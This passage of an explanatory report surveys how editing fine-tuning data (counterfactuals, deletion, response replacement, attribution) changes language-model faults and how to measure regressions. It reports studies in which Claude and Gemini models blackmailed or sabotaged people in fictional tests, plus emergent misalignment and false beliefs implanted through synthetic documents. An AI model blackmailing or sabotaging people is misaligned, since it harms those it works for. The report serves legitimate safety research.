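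### Adding counterfactual examples

Developers can also add edited copies of examples instead of changing the originals. A counterfactual example is a copy with the smallest change that makes a different label correct. It serves the same purpose as the ten sound questions in the first table, because it keeps most of the original's incidental features but changes the reason for the label. Earlier studies, including one by Kaushik and colleagues in 2019, had found that training on such examples improves accuracy on data from other sources, and attributed the gain to models relying less on artifacts.

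*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on counterfactual posts creates a new problem in detecting sexism and hate speech. The study compared models trained only on original posts with models trained after some of those posts were replaced with counterfactual ones. The tests included harmless posts that mention women or minority groups, since people often mention these groups when they report abuse or describe their own lives.

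Training a BERT sexism classifier with counterfactuals raised its overall F1 score on posts containing gendered words from 0.57 to 0.65. The share of sexist posts it missed fell from 64% to 33%, but the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from 16% to 37%. The test had 1,046 harmless posts, so a moderator who trusted the model could have removed about 220 more of them.

The kind of change made to each post helps to explain this. Suppose an annotator has to turn "Women can't drive" into a post that isn't sexist. The annotator could replace the gendered word, giving "Teenagers can't drive". The two posts then differ only in that word, so a model can learn to treat "women" as a sign of sexism and wrongly flag a post about women winning the vote. If the annotator instead writes "Women can drive", the gendered word appears in both posts, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart.

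Sen and colleagues trained separate models on these two kinds of edit. On HateCheck, a set of test cases designed to be difficult, models trained on edits to identity terms had the highest rate of false alarms for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, training on an equal mixture of the two kinds reduced false alarms without lowering the F1 score. On ordinary posts, the ranking was less clear.

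Counterfactual examples don't always increase false alarms. On HateCheck, the BERT model for hate speech wrongly flagged 24% of harmless cases before training with counterfactuals and 8% after. More than half of the counterfactual edits for hate speech changed emotional words, and the new model correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims".

A counterfactual pair removes one artifact by making it the same in both examples, but whatever differs between them becomes a stronger signal. If that difference only sometimes justifies the label, the repair replaces one shortcut with another. Overall accuracy can still rise, as it did for sexism detection, because the old shortcut caused more errors than the new one.

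### Training on examples close to the test

When a model fails a test, an obvious response is to generate similar examples and train the model on good answers to them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this after finding that Claude would sometimes blackmail people or sabotage their work in fictional scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios like those in the test, keeping only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

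They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the assistant was more likely to explain why it wouldn't take the harmful option, whereas in the first set it often just ignored that option. Training on the new responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and using about three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

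Both sets showed the right action in nearly the same situations, so the difference came from what else the responses contained. A transcript in which the assistant does its work and never mentions the chance to blackmail somebody is a correct example, but it contains little about why blackmail is wrong.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the test, even with the better responses, reduced misbehaviour on the test but didn't improve the results of a separate automated audit. They consider this risky because the test can no longer reveal a problem that remains elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap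 the training data caused.

In another dataset, much less similar to the test, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives advice. Training on its 3 million tokens reduced misbehaviour on the test about as much as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, which was 28 times larger. The model trained on the advice dataset also did better on the broader audit.

The content of the responses also mattered here. Claude reviewed and rewrote each response against Anthropic's written principles for the model. Misbehaviour was 19% without that step, but 2% without the revision of the users' questions, which is within the margin of error of the full method's result. The unrevised responses were on the right topic and in the right format, but training on them fixed very little of the misbehaviour.

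These experiments used one company's models and a few invented scenarios. They are good evidence that training on near copies of a test can leave the wider fault in place, but they don't show that dissimilar data is always better. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the problem is sensible for a narrow fault, such as one specific way of tricking a model.

### Added documents and their topic

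A correction to a fact can have the opposite problem and spread too far. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues studied how firmly language models adopt facts from added documents. They used false claims because a model's belief in them is easy to trace to the new data. For each claim, they generated 40,000 varied documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them.

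The models often adopted the facts, but they also brought up the topic where it didn't belong. One set of documents described a successful approval process for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on them might mention the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. The documents had taught the model a claim about Relyvrio, but also that Relyvrio is a common topic.

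Adding an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced these intrusions. Slocum and colleagues reduced them further by putting a short tag at the start of each document and excluding the tag from the loss. The model could then link the topic to the tag instead of raising it everywhere. Even with both measures, it mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

Making the documents more similar to one another is a poor way to limit the spread. When all 40,000 texts paraphrased a single description, the models did about as well on direct questions about the fact, but much worse when they had to use it in related reasoning. A developer who tested the correction only with direct questions wouldn't notice the difference.

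### Warnings in the training text

Developers sometimes want to keep a bad example and mark it as bad, hoping the model will learn what to avoid. Enkhbayar (2025) tested this in *Learning from Negative Examples*, using insecure code and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how often the model's own code contained the insecure patterns.

| Added training data | Outputs with insecure code |
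|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code without a warning | 83.3% |
| Insecure code marked "DO NOT USE" or similar | 76.7% |
| Written descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, such as in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warning was supposed to prevent the model from writing insecure code, but it made little difference to what the model learned. The model trained on marked code included the warning in every output, so it had learned to write "DO NOT USE" and then the insecure code. A user would at least see the warning, but would still receive insecure code.

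The rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. That sample is big enough to show a large increase over the original model, but too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the warning. Enkhbayar notes that the results may not hold for larger models or other kinds of text.

Slocum and colleagues found something similar in a much larger model. They put a disclaimer at the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and would make models believe something false. A second version of the disclaimer also identified the false claims. When asked directly, the models identified these documents as untrustworthy. Yet in training, the disclaimers weakened belief in blatantly false claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. Keeping a plausible error in the training data with a correction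 attached may therefore be more dangerous than keeping an absurd one.

One kind of marking that did work was an instruction, at the start of each training conversation, to pretend the false facts were true. When Slocum and colleagues removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted those facts. The instruction gave a reason for the assistant to repeat a falsehood, so the model could learn to do so only when the instruction was present. With the disclaimers, the model was still learning to produce the false text, and no training example showed it rejecting the claim in response to the disclaimer.

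## When deleting the suspected examples fails or makes matters worse

Deleting suspected examples has removed some faults in language models almost completely and left others as strong as before, even when researchers deleted a quarter of the data. It has worked best when a limited set of examples caused the fault and the rest of the data didn't also reinforce it. Deletion can look like the safest edit because, unlike rewriting responses, it adds no text from which the model could learn a stray phrase or a generic refusal.

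### Preference pairs that rewarded compliance

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, Goodfire, 2026) traced a fault that nobody had planted. The open language model OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the model still refused plain harmful requests but often complied when a request included a formatting instruction. For example, it never agreed to a plain request for a false message about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request set a limit of 50 words.

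Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts on which the DPO model complied and the earlier model refused. For each prompt, they calculated the difference between the activations for the two responses, then averaged these differences into a single direction, called a probe. They calculated the same difference between the accepted and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely it matched the probe. In the top pairs, the prompt was harmful, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused.

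They retrained the model after three different edits and tested it on 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Edit | Fall in harmful responses | Mathematics score (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | No noticeable change |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels in those pairs | 78% | Small loss |
| Delete every pair with a response from four suspect source models | 84% | No significant change |

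The DPO loss on one pair shows why swapping is the stronger edit. It is

−log σ(β(*a* − *r*)),

where *a* and *r* are the changes in the log-probability of the accepted and rejected responses since DPO began, β is a constant, and σ turns a number into a probability. At the start, *a* and *r* are both zero, and every pair pushes *a* − *r* upwards with a force of β/2. Deleting the pair reduces the force to zero. Swapping the labels changes it to −β/2, which is twice as large a change.

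Swapping also does more damage than deletion when the original order was right. The dataset's creators had GPT-4o grade several models' responses and chose the highest-graded one. Swapping a correctly ordered pair trains the model towards the worse answer, and mathematics performance fell further as Xiao and Aranguri swapped more pairs. Their main text reports no harm from deletion on XSTest, the over-refusal test, but their appendix reports slightly more over-refusal after deletion and after swapping.

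The 84% result isn't directly comparable with the other two. Twenty models wrote the responses. If they contributed equally, dropping four would delete about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 140,000. The ranking methods also produced different lists of four models to drop.

Other datasets have this problem too. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* (2026) reports that DPO on two public preference datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with certain harmful requests.

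### Planted errors and narrow topics

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors so they would know which examples were at fault. They chose 20 facts or categories, such as "Microsoft" as the maker of a product, and put a fixed wrong answer, such as "Google", in half of the relevant training examples. After fine-tuning, they collected the test questions that a model always answered with the planted error. They then deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained. The table shows how often the planted errors remained.

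| Ranking method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Dot product of gradients | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Cosine of gradients | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

The starting rate was 100% because of how Jiao and colleagues selected the questions. Some of the fall may therefore be due to chance, since a retrained model can answer a borderline question differently no matter what was edited. They list no results for deleting random examples for comparison. But every method deleted the same number of examples, so the gap between 32.5% and 1.0% for the largest model is good evidence that the choice of examples mattered.

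These conditions are close to ideal for deletion. Each entity had on average about 60 corrupted examples and about as many correct ones, so removing ten of the corrupted examples could shift the model towards the correct answer, which the data already contained.

Deletion can also work for a whole topic if little else in the data teaches it. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, researchers pretrained models without text about dangerous biology, then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject. The models improved but remained noticeably weaker on it than the unfiltered baseline.

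### Habits that survive deletion

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tried to remove seven broader habits from OLMo 3 7B:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal views
- leaning towards the Chinese government's views
- telling users that their feelings are valid
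- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

To save compute, they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the original dataset. They ranked the examples for each habit using EK-FAC, activations, a probe, and a language-model judge that read every example. They then deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the results with those from deleting the same number of examples at random.

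For most habits, targeted deletion did no better than random deletion. One such habit was telling users that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet deleting 2,500 examples chosen for this habit did not change how often the model said it. Refusal was the exception, because deleting the examples that either the probe or the judge picked did reduce it.

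#### The positive control

The ranking methods may have been bad at finding the right examples, so Rosser and Lee also tested them on a fault with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then used each method to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to delete.

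| Deletion method | Bad-advice examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly worked here, so they probably failed on the broad habits more because of the habits than because of the methods. EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the activation method did but barely beat random deletion, so the amount of bad data a method removes is evidently a poor guide to how much the model will improve.

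#### Training without the habit's examples

Rosser and Lee next trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. All the habits except refusal still appeared, although bold text and validating feelings were weaker. They then added the top quarter of refusal examples to the coding data, and refusal returned. This supports the idea that specific examples teach refusal while many kinds of data bring out the other habits.

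They suggest that the fine-tuning data may all carry a faint trace of each habit, or that the model may have acquired the habits earlier, as part of a general assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning brings out. OLMo 3 had already trained on 100 billion tokens that included conversations and instructions. Before any fine-tuning, making the model begin its reasoning with "Okay," moved most of its habits towards those of the fine-tuned model, but it didn't increase refusal.

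The second explanation doesn't account for every failure. The model seemed to learn to validate feelings during fine-tuning, yet deletion still didn't remove the habit. When Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of OLMo 3 that hadn't been trained on the 100 billion tokens, deletion worked somewhat better for that habit, but still less well than they expected.

The fine-tuning was also weak. On a check of whether a response was usable at all, the model scored above zero only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. A fully trained model might depend more on its fine-tuning data.

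#### The bold-text experiment

Bold text is the easiest of these habits to find, because two asterisks mark it. Rosser and Lee removed every such marker from the training data and retrained the model, but the share of its answers that used bold didn't fall.

A commenter who tried a quick replication with Claude's help got a different result, reporting that removing bold from the right data did reduce the habit. The commenter understood the original experiment to have edited only the coding examples, but the post describes removing the markers from all the training data.

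The commenter also found that the model used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, not 29%, perhaps because the questions were different. If 69% is right, fine-tuning added less bold text than the original experiment suggested, and there was less for edits to the fine-tuning data to remove. The commenter warned that the replication could contain subtle errors, so the bold-text result remains unsettled.

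### Replacing responses when deletion fails

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of why deletion often fails. After fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash had three unwanted traits. It expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising documents from that year, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's training data, keeping the prompts the same but varying which model had written the responses. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the researchers used the original OLMo responses, which came from other companies' models. Distress fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model had written the responses.

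They then looked for smaller sets of prompts that mattered. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had a Gemini or OLMo response that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved roleplay. Using Gemini responses for the date prompts and OLMo responses for the rest produced date confusion, while the reverse prevented it. Swapping the responses to the roleplay prompts in the same way had the same effect on blackmail.

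But dropping those prompts from the Gemini data barely changed either trait. The model still trained on more than 9,000 Gemini responses, none of which showed it another way to handle dates. Replacing the 734 responses kept the same situations in the data and showed the model a different way to respond to them.

Luo and colleagues found that rewriting responses changes behaviour more than deleting examples. In their safety experiment, deleting the examples expected to most strengthen refusal lowered the score on harmful prompts by the same small amount as deleting those expected to most weaken it.

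#### Seven explanations

Google DeepMind considered seven explanations for why a trait survives deletion. The table summarises what the experiments imply for each.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them. | This fits the results, but no experiment isolated it. |
| In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from unrelated data because both started from the same parameters. | The two Gemini models had different starting parameters, which counts against this. |
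| The model recognises itself as Gemini and adopts a persona it learned in pretraining. | The three traits responded differently, which counts against a single "Gemini" persona. |
| The model infers what kind of assistant would have written the remaining data, and that assistant has the trait. | Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, which is mild support. |
| The prompts don't show how to behave in the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining. | Changing only the responses removed date confusion and blackmail, so this doesn't explain them. It could explain distress. |
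| Certain prompts produce the trait, whoever answers them. | The same evidence applies. |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the later training. | OLMo responses removed date confusion and blackmail, which rules this out for those two traits. |

Two possible explanations remain for the date confusion and blackmail. The model may be learning from mild examples that the filter missed, or it may be inferring a whole character for the assistant from thousands of ordinary responses. A better filter could catch the mild examples, but in the second case there may be no small set of examples to delete.

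The blackmail result is less certain than the date confusion result. OLMo may avoid blackmail partly because it rarely notices the opportunity. However, Gemini trained on OLMo responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than Gemini trained on other responses, and it was the least likely to attempt blackmail when it noticed.

Replacing responses can also introduce a new fault. In one run, the researchers replaced OLMo's responses to 89 prompts with Gemini's. The prompts came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the models had refused each of them. Blackmail increased, even though these prompts made up less than 1% of the data. A developer who uses another model's refusals to fix one problem could therefore introduce a trait with no obvious connection to those refusals.

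### Deletion that makes the fault worse

Deleting bad examples can also strengthen the behaviour they cause. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then deleted different fifths of them. They trained 12 models for each deletion, with different starting parameters and data orders.

| Fifth of the examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
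|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, as rated by WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful, as rated by WildGuard | About 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful text. All five deletions removed only bad advice, but one of them raised misalignment by nearly ten points. A developer who judged progress by the number of bad examples removed would have counted that deletion as an improvement equal to the other four.

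Training on the least influential examples alone still produced a misaligned model, but these examples had a weaker effect than the others and probably diluted the others' effect. Shorter training doesn't explain the result, because repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps the same made almost no difference.

Influence rankings also don't transfer reliably between models. For bad advice about cars, correlations between different models' rankings were mostly 0.3 to 0.6. For career and educational advice, some were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A list of examples to delete from one model's data may therefore be a poor guide for its successor, even if the developer trains both on the same data.

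### Why a better detector can be a worse guide

Paulo and colleagues also trained a model on equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet using WildGuard to choose which examples to delete worked no better than using EK-FAC.

Suppose 1,000 training examples are harmful, 200 of them cause 80% of the misbehaviour, and the developer will delete only 200 examples. A detector that perfectly separates harmful examples from harmless ones may still rank the harmful ones without regard to their effect. If the effects add up, deleting its top 200 would then remove 20% of the misbehaviour on average. An attribution method that finds 150 of the 200 most influential examples and wrongly picks 50 harmless ones would remove 60%.

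If the developer can delete all 1,000, the perfect detector works better. Rosser and Lee's financial-advice test was close to this case, since the number of deletions equalled the number of bad examples and the judge removed 97% of the bad examples.

*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, makes a similar distinction. Removing all the data that carry some mechanism may change a behaviour, but such a change doesn't show that a ranking can pick out the most consequential examples among them.

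Jiao and colleagues found a similar mismatch with Llama 3.1-8B. Comparing internal representations scored 0.989 at detecting unsafe examples, where 1 is perfect, while LESS, a method based on gradient similarity, scored only 0.627. But when the researchers deleted the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model, deletion guided by LESS left fewer unsafe responses on all three tests.

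| Test | Unsafe responses, representations | Unsafe responses, LESS |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| XSTest-response | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 74.0% | 55.3% |

The percentages suggest that each test had only 10 to 30 prompts, answered five times each, so the smaller gaps may be chance.

When Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals of toxic prompts to the training data, attribution methods often flagged the refusals as unsafe because they resembled the unsafe examples. The score for LESS, one of the attribution methods, fell to 0.372, while the score for WildGuard, a moderation classifier, barely changed. Deleting the flagged refusals would remove examples from which the model learns to respond safely. Jiao and colleagues didn't retrain models in that setting, so we don't know how much damage the deletion would do.

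### When a surviving fault looks fixed

If a developer deletes every training example that displays a fault, then searches the data again and finds none, that is only weak evidence that the retrained model will no longer have the fault. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a model trained without the date prompts still doubted the year, even though an automated check found no remaining response that mentioned a date.

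A drop in the error rate doesn't prove that the method found the right examples. In the financial-advice test, deleting the examples that EK-FAC picked out lowered misalignment from 18.7% to 12.2%, a cut of about a third. But deleting random examples lowered it to 13.9%. With about 800 answers per model, the difference between the two results is roughly one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Without the random deletion for comparison, a developer might credit the whole improvement to finding the right examples.

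Retraining can also fail in a way that looks like a successful repair. In one of Rosser and Lee's runs, deleting examples chosen by a probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks. But the retrained model scored like the model before fine-tuning on every other habit too, because the fine-tuning had mostly failed to turn it into an assistant.

### What larger deletions remove

When deleting 10% of the data doesn't work, deleting more may not help. Rosser and Lee tried progressively larger deletions to reduce a model's habit of presenting both sides. The habit weakened, but it weakened just as much when they deleted examples at random. Models that scored lower on the habits also often scored lower as assistants. A developer who kept deleting until the habit disappeared might end up with a model that had learned little from fine-tuning.

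In pretraining, even text that looks worthless can be useful. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of web text and on five filtered versions of it, which kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss if training lasted long enough.

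They also added documents with shuffled words. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model improved on most of these mixtures. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so it provides some evidence that the two are connected.

Developers still have reason to filter. For a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text from one standard filter at about 10³⁰ computing operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They tested only one common type of model and didn't include any later training. Their results are a reason to keep odd or low-quality text but not wrong labels, because they expect false statements to remain harmful. A model trained on many repetitions of the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France, for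 example, should learn the error.

Earlier work also found that the best amount of filtering depends on compute. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a filter that kept about 10% of the data raised the average accuracy of image-text models by 7.5% with a small training budget. The advantage disappeared with a larger budget, as the models saw each remaining example about 32 times.

Heavy filtering can hurt performance even when no text is repeated. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), models saw each text only once. Keeping only the best 3% of the text worked best at small training budgets, but lighter filtering worked better at larger ones. This shift was much more gradual when the model's size stayed fixed, so a developer can probably delete more data without losing performance when retraining a model of the same size than when training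 a larger one.

Deleting unwanted text can also make later safety training harder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites several studies in which removing toxic text from pretraining data made models less toxic but also harder to train to respond well to toxic requests. In the paper's own experiments, however, removing individual tokens related to an unwanted capability produced models that learned to refuse better than an unfiltered model did.

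## Measuring what a correction breaks and for whom

Suppose a developer tests a model on the same 1,000 cases before and after a data edit. The old model gets 900 right and the corrected model gets 920. Comparing the answers case by case shows that the edit fixed 50 cases and broke 30.

| | Corrected model right | Corrected model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 |

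Average accuracy reflects only the difference between the 50 cases fixed and the 30 broken. An edit that fixed 20 cases and broke none would also score 92%, and so would one that fixed all 100 errors and broke 80 other cases.

The average also doesn't show where the broken cases are. Suppose all 30 fall in one slice, a subset of inputs or users that share a property, such as questions from people on a rare type of visa. The old model got 54 of the slice's 60 cases right, and the corrected model gets 24. Accuracy drops from 90% to 40% for these users, while it rises from 90% to 95% on the other 940 cases.

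### Negative flips and backward compatibility

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as

(cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / (all cases).

In the example, the rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. Some later papers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 3.3%. The choice of denominator matters more when the old model is weak. If it had got only 400 cases right, the same 30 flips would be 3% by the first definition and 7.5% by the second.

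Backward compatibility is a term from software engineering, where an update is compatible if everything that relied on the old version still works. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measure it in two ways:

trust compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right)

error compatibility = (cases both models get wrong) / (cases the new model gets wrong).

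Here the trust compatibility is 870/900, or 96.7%, so the corrected model keeps nearly all the old right answers. The error compatibility is 50/80, or 62.5%, so more than a third of the corrected model's errors are new. In the visa slice, trust compatibility is only 24/54, or 44%.

### People who had learned when to trust the old model

New errors do extra harm when they occur where people have learned to rely on a model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a model's predictions for elderly patients. An update makes the model more accurate overall but introduces errors for elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting those predictions.

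They tested this with paid online workers playing a game. In each of 150 rounds, an AI assistant classified an object as defective or not. The worker could accept the answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the correct answer for no net gain. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects the assistant got wrong, such as blue squares.

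After 75 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which the assistant made errors only on objects it had already got wrong, such as small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on new kinds of object. Compared with workers whose assistant never changed, those with the compatible update earned more and those with the incompatible update earned less, even though their assistant had become more accurate. The penalty for a wrong answer was deliberately high, so the loss would probably be smaller with a lower one.

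Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000. For one model that predicted deaths in hospital, the larger dataset clearly improved performance, but the new model was correct on only 40% of the cases that the old model had predicted correctly.

### Harm that a check by class can miss

Srivastava and colleagues tested what happens when developers add a larger but partly mislabelled set of examples. In one experiment, they flipped some of the labels on film reviews containing the word "comedy", as might happen if a program that collects star ratings misread one website. When they flipped between 40% and 47% of these labels, the new model became more accurate on both positive and negative reviews, but less accurate on comedies. A developer who checked each class separately would have seen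 only improvements. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips (reviews the old model got right and the new one got wrong), compared with 20% when the added labels were clean. Reading through these reviews would therefore have pointed to the fault.

Another experiment used images of printed and handwritten characters. The larger dataset had 25% label noise, which swapped the labels of characters such as the letter "o" and the digit "0". Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit "0" fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital "Z" fell from 79% to 21%, although none of the wrong labels involved that letter. A developer who tested only the characters with suspect labels would have missed the drop for "Z".

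### Flips that any retraining would cause

Some negative flips come from randomness in training rather than from the edit. Yan and colleagues compared two large image classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters. Each classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, replacing one model with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the test images, even though the data and overall accuracy stayed the same.

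Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT twice, with different seeds. Changing the seed alone broke between 2.3% and 4.2% of test cases on four tasks, and 11.4% on a task with only 2,500 training examples. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports a minimum of 1.55% for models that produce structured outputs such as parse trees.

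Models can have nearly the same accuracy and still get different questions wrong. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned a model with five random seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the average accuracy was 85.05% and varied by less than half a point. On average, two of the models were both right on 82.44% of the questions, so replacing one with another would turn right answers into wrong ones on about 2.6% of the questions.

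Scores for a whole behaviour can vary too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the most extreme case was a small Llama model whose harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A developer who retrained only once could mistake that gap for the effect of an edit. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the variance between training runs at roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report.

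In the comparison of 16 repair methods for image classifiers, methods that work on the whole model broke 1.94% of test inputs. That is within the range a new seed alone can produce, so some of the damage may have come from retraining itself. However, the seed range comes from different models and tasks.

### Subtracting the retraining noise

To separate the two, a developer can train two new models with the same new seed, one on the edited data and one on the original data, and compare each with the deployed model. The estimate is

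flips due to the edit = (flips from deployed to edited model) − (flips from deployed to unedited retrained model),

averaged over several seeds.

Suppose the edited model breaks 30 of 1,000 cases and retraining on the original data breaks 22 on average. The edit then accounts for about 8. If 9 of the 30 are in a slice of 60 cases where retraining alone breaks about 1, nearly all the harm from the edit falls on that slice. The edit raises the overall rate of broken cases by less than one percentage point, but it turns right answers into wrong ones in about 13% of the slice.

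Figures from Xie and colleagues show how much accounting for the random seed can change a conclusion. When they replaced BERT with a larger version on a task of detecting duplicate questions, accuracy rose by 0.35 points and 2.82% of cases broke, about eight times the gain. But changing only the seed of the original BERT broke 2.32%, so the larger model accounts for only about 0.5 points of the 2.82%. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the larger model broke slightly fewer cases than a new seed did.

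The total can also hide harm, because improvements and losses cancel. Let *p* be the chance that a model trained on the original data gets a case right, and *q* the chance after the edit. Replacing one original-data model with another breaks the case with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and replacing it with an edited model does so with probability *p*(1 − *q*). The difference is

*p*(*p* − *q*),

which is positive for cases the edit harms and negative for cases it helps. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, it is 0.36. But nine other cases on which the edit raised the chance from 0.9 to 0.95 would cancel more than that. The subtraction has to be done slice by slice.

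*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) applies a similar correction to a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. It measures how often answers differ before and after the documents change, then subtracts how often repeated answers from the same version differ. In a test of 100 questions, 7 to 9 percentage points of disagreement remained, while the share of exactly correct answers rose from 38% to 41%. The disagreement figures count any changed answer, not only those that went from right to wrong.

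More test questions can't replace more training runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) treats each training run as one observation, however many prompts the model answers, because the same randomness in training affects all of that model's answers. Changing the data can also add its own noise. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), averaging models trained on different random samples of the data made predictions more stable, while averaging models that differed only in their seeds didn't do so consistently. Deleting a matched random set of examples is therefore a better baseline for a targeted deletion than changing only the seed.

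Subtracting the flips caused by the random seed shows what the edit did, but users experience all the flips. A user who loses a right answer is just as badly off whether the seed or the edit caused the loss.

There are ways to reduce both kinds. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty during training when the new model errs on an example the old model got right, which amounts to giving those examples more weight. Yan and colleagues found this unreliable. It lowered the negative flip rate, the share of examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, only from 6.44% to 5.72% on one image dataset, and raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on another. Training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with more weight on examples the old model got right, lowered the rates to 2.35% and 2.71% with little loss of accuracy. In a data edit, though, imitation could preserve the error the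 developer wants to remove.

### Updates to language models

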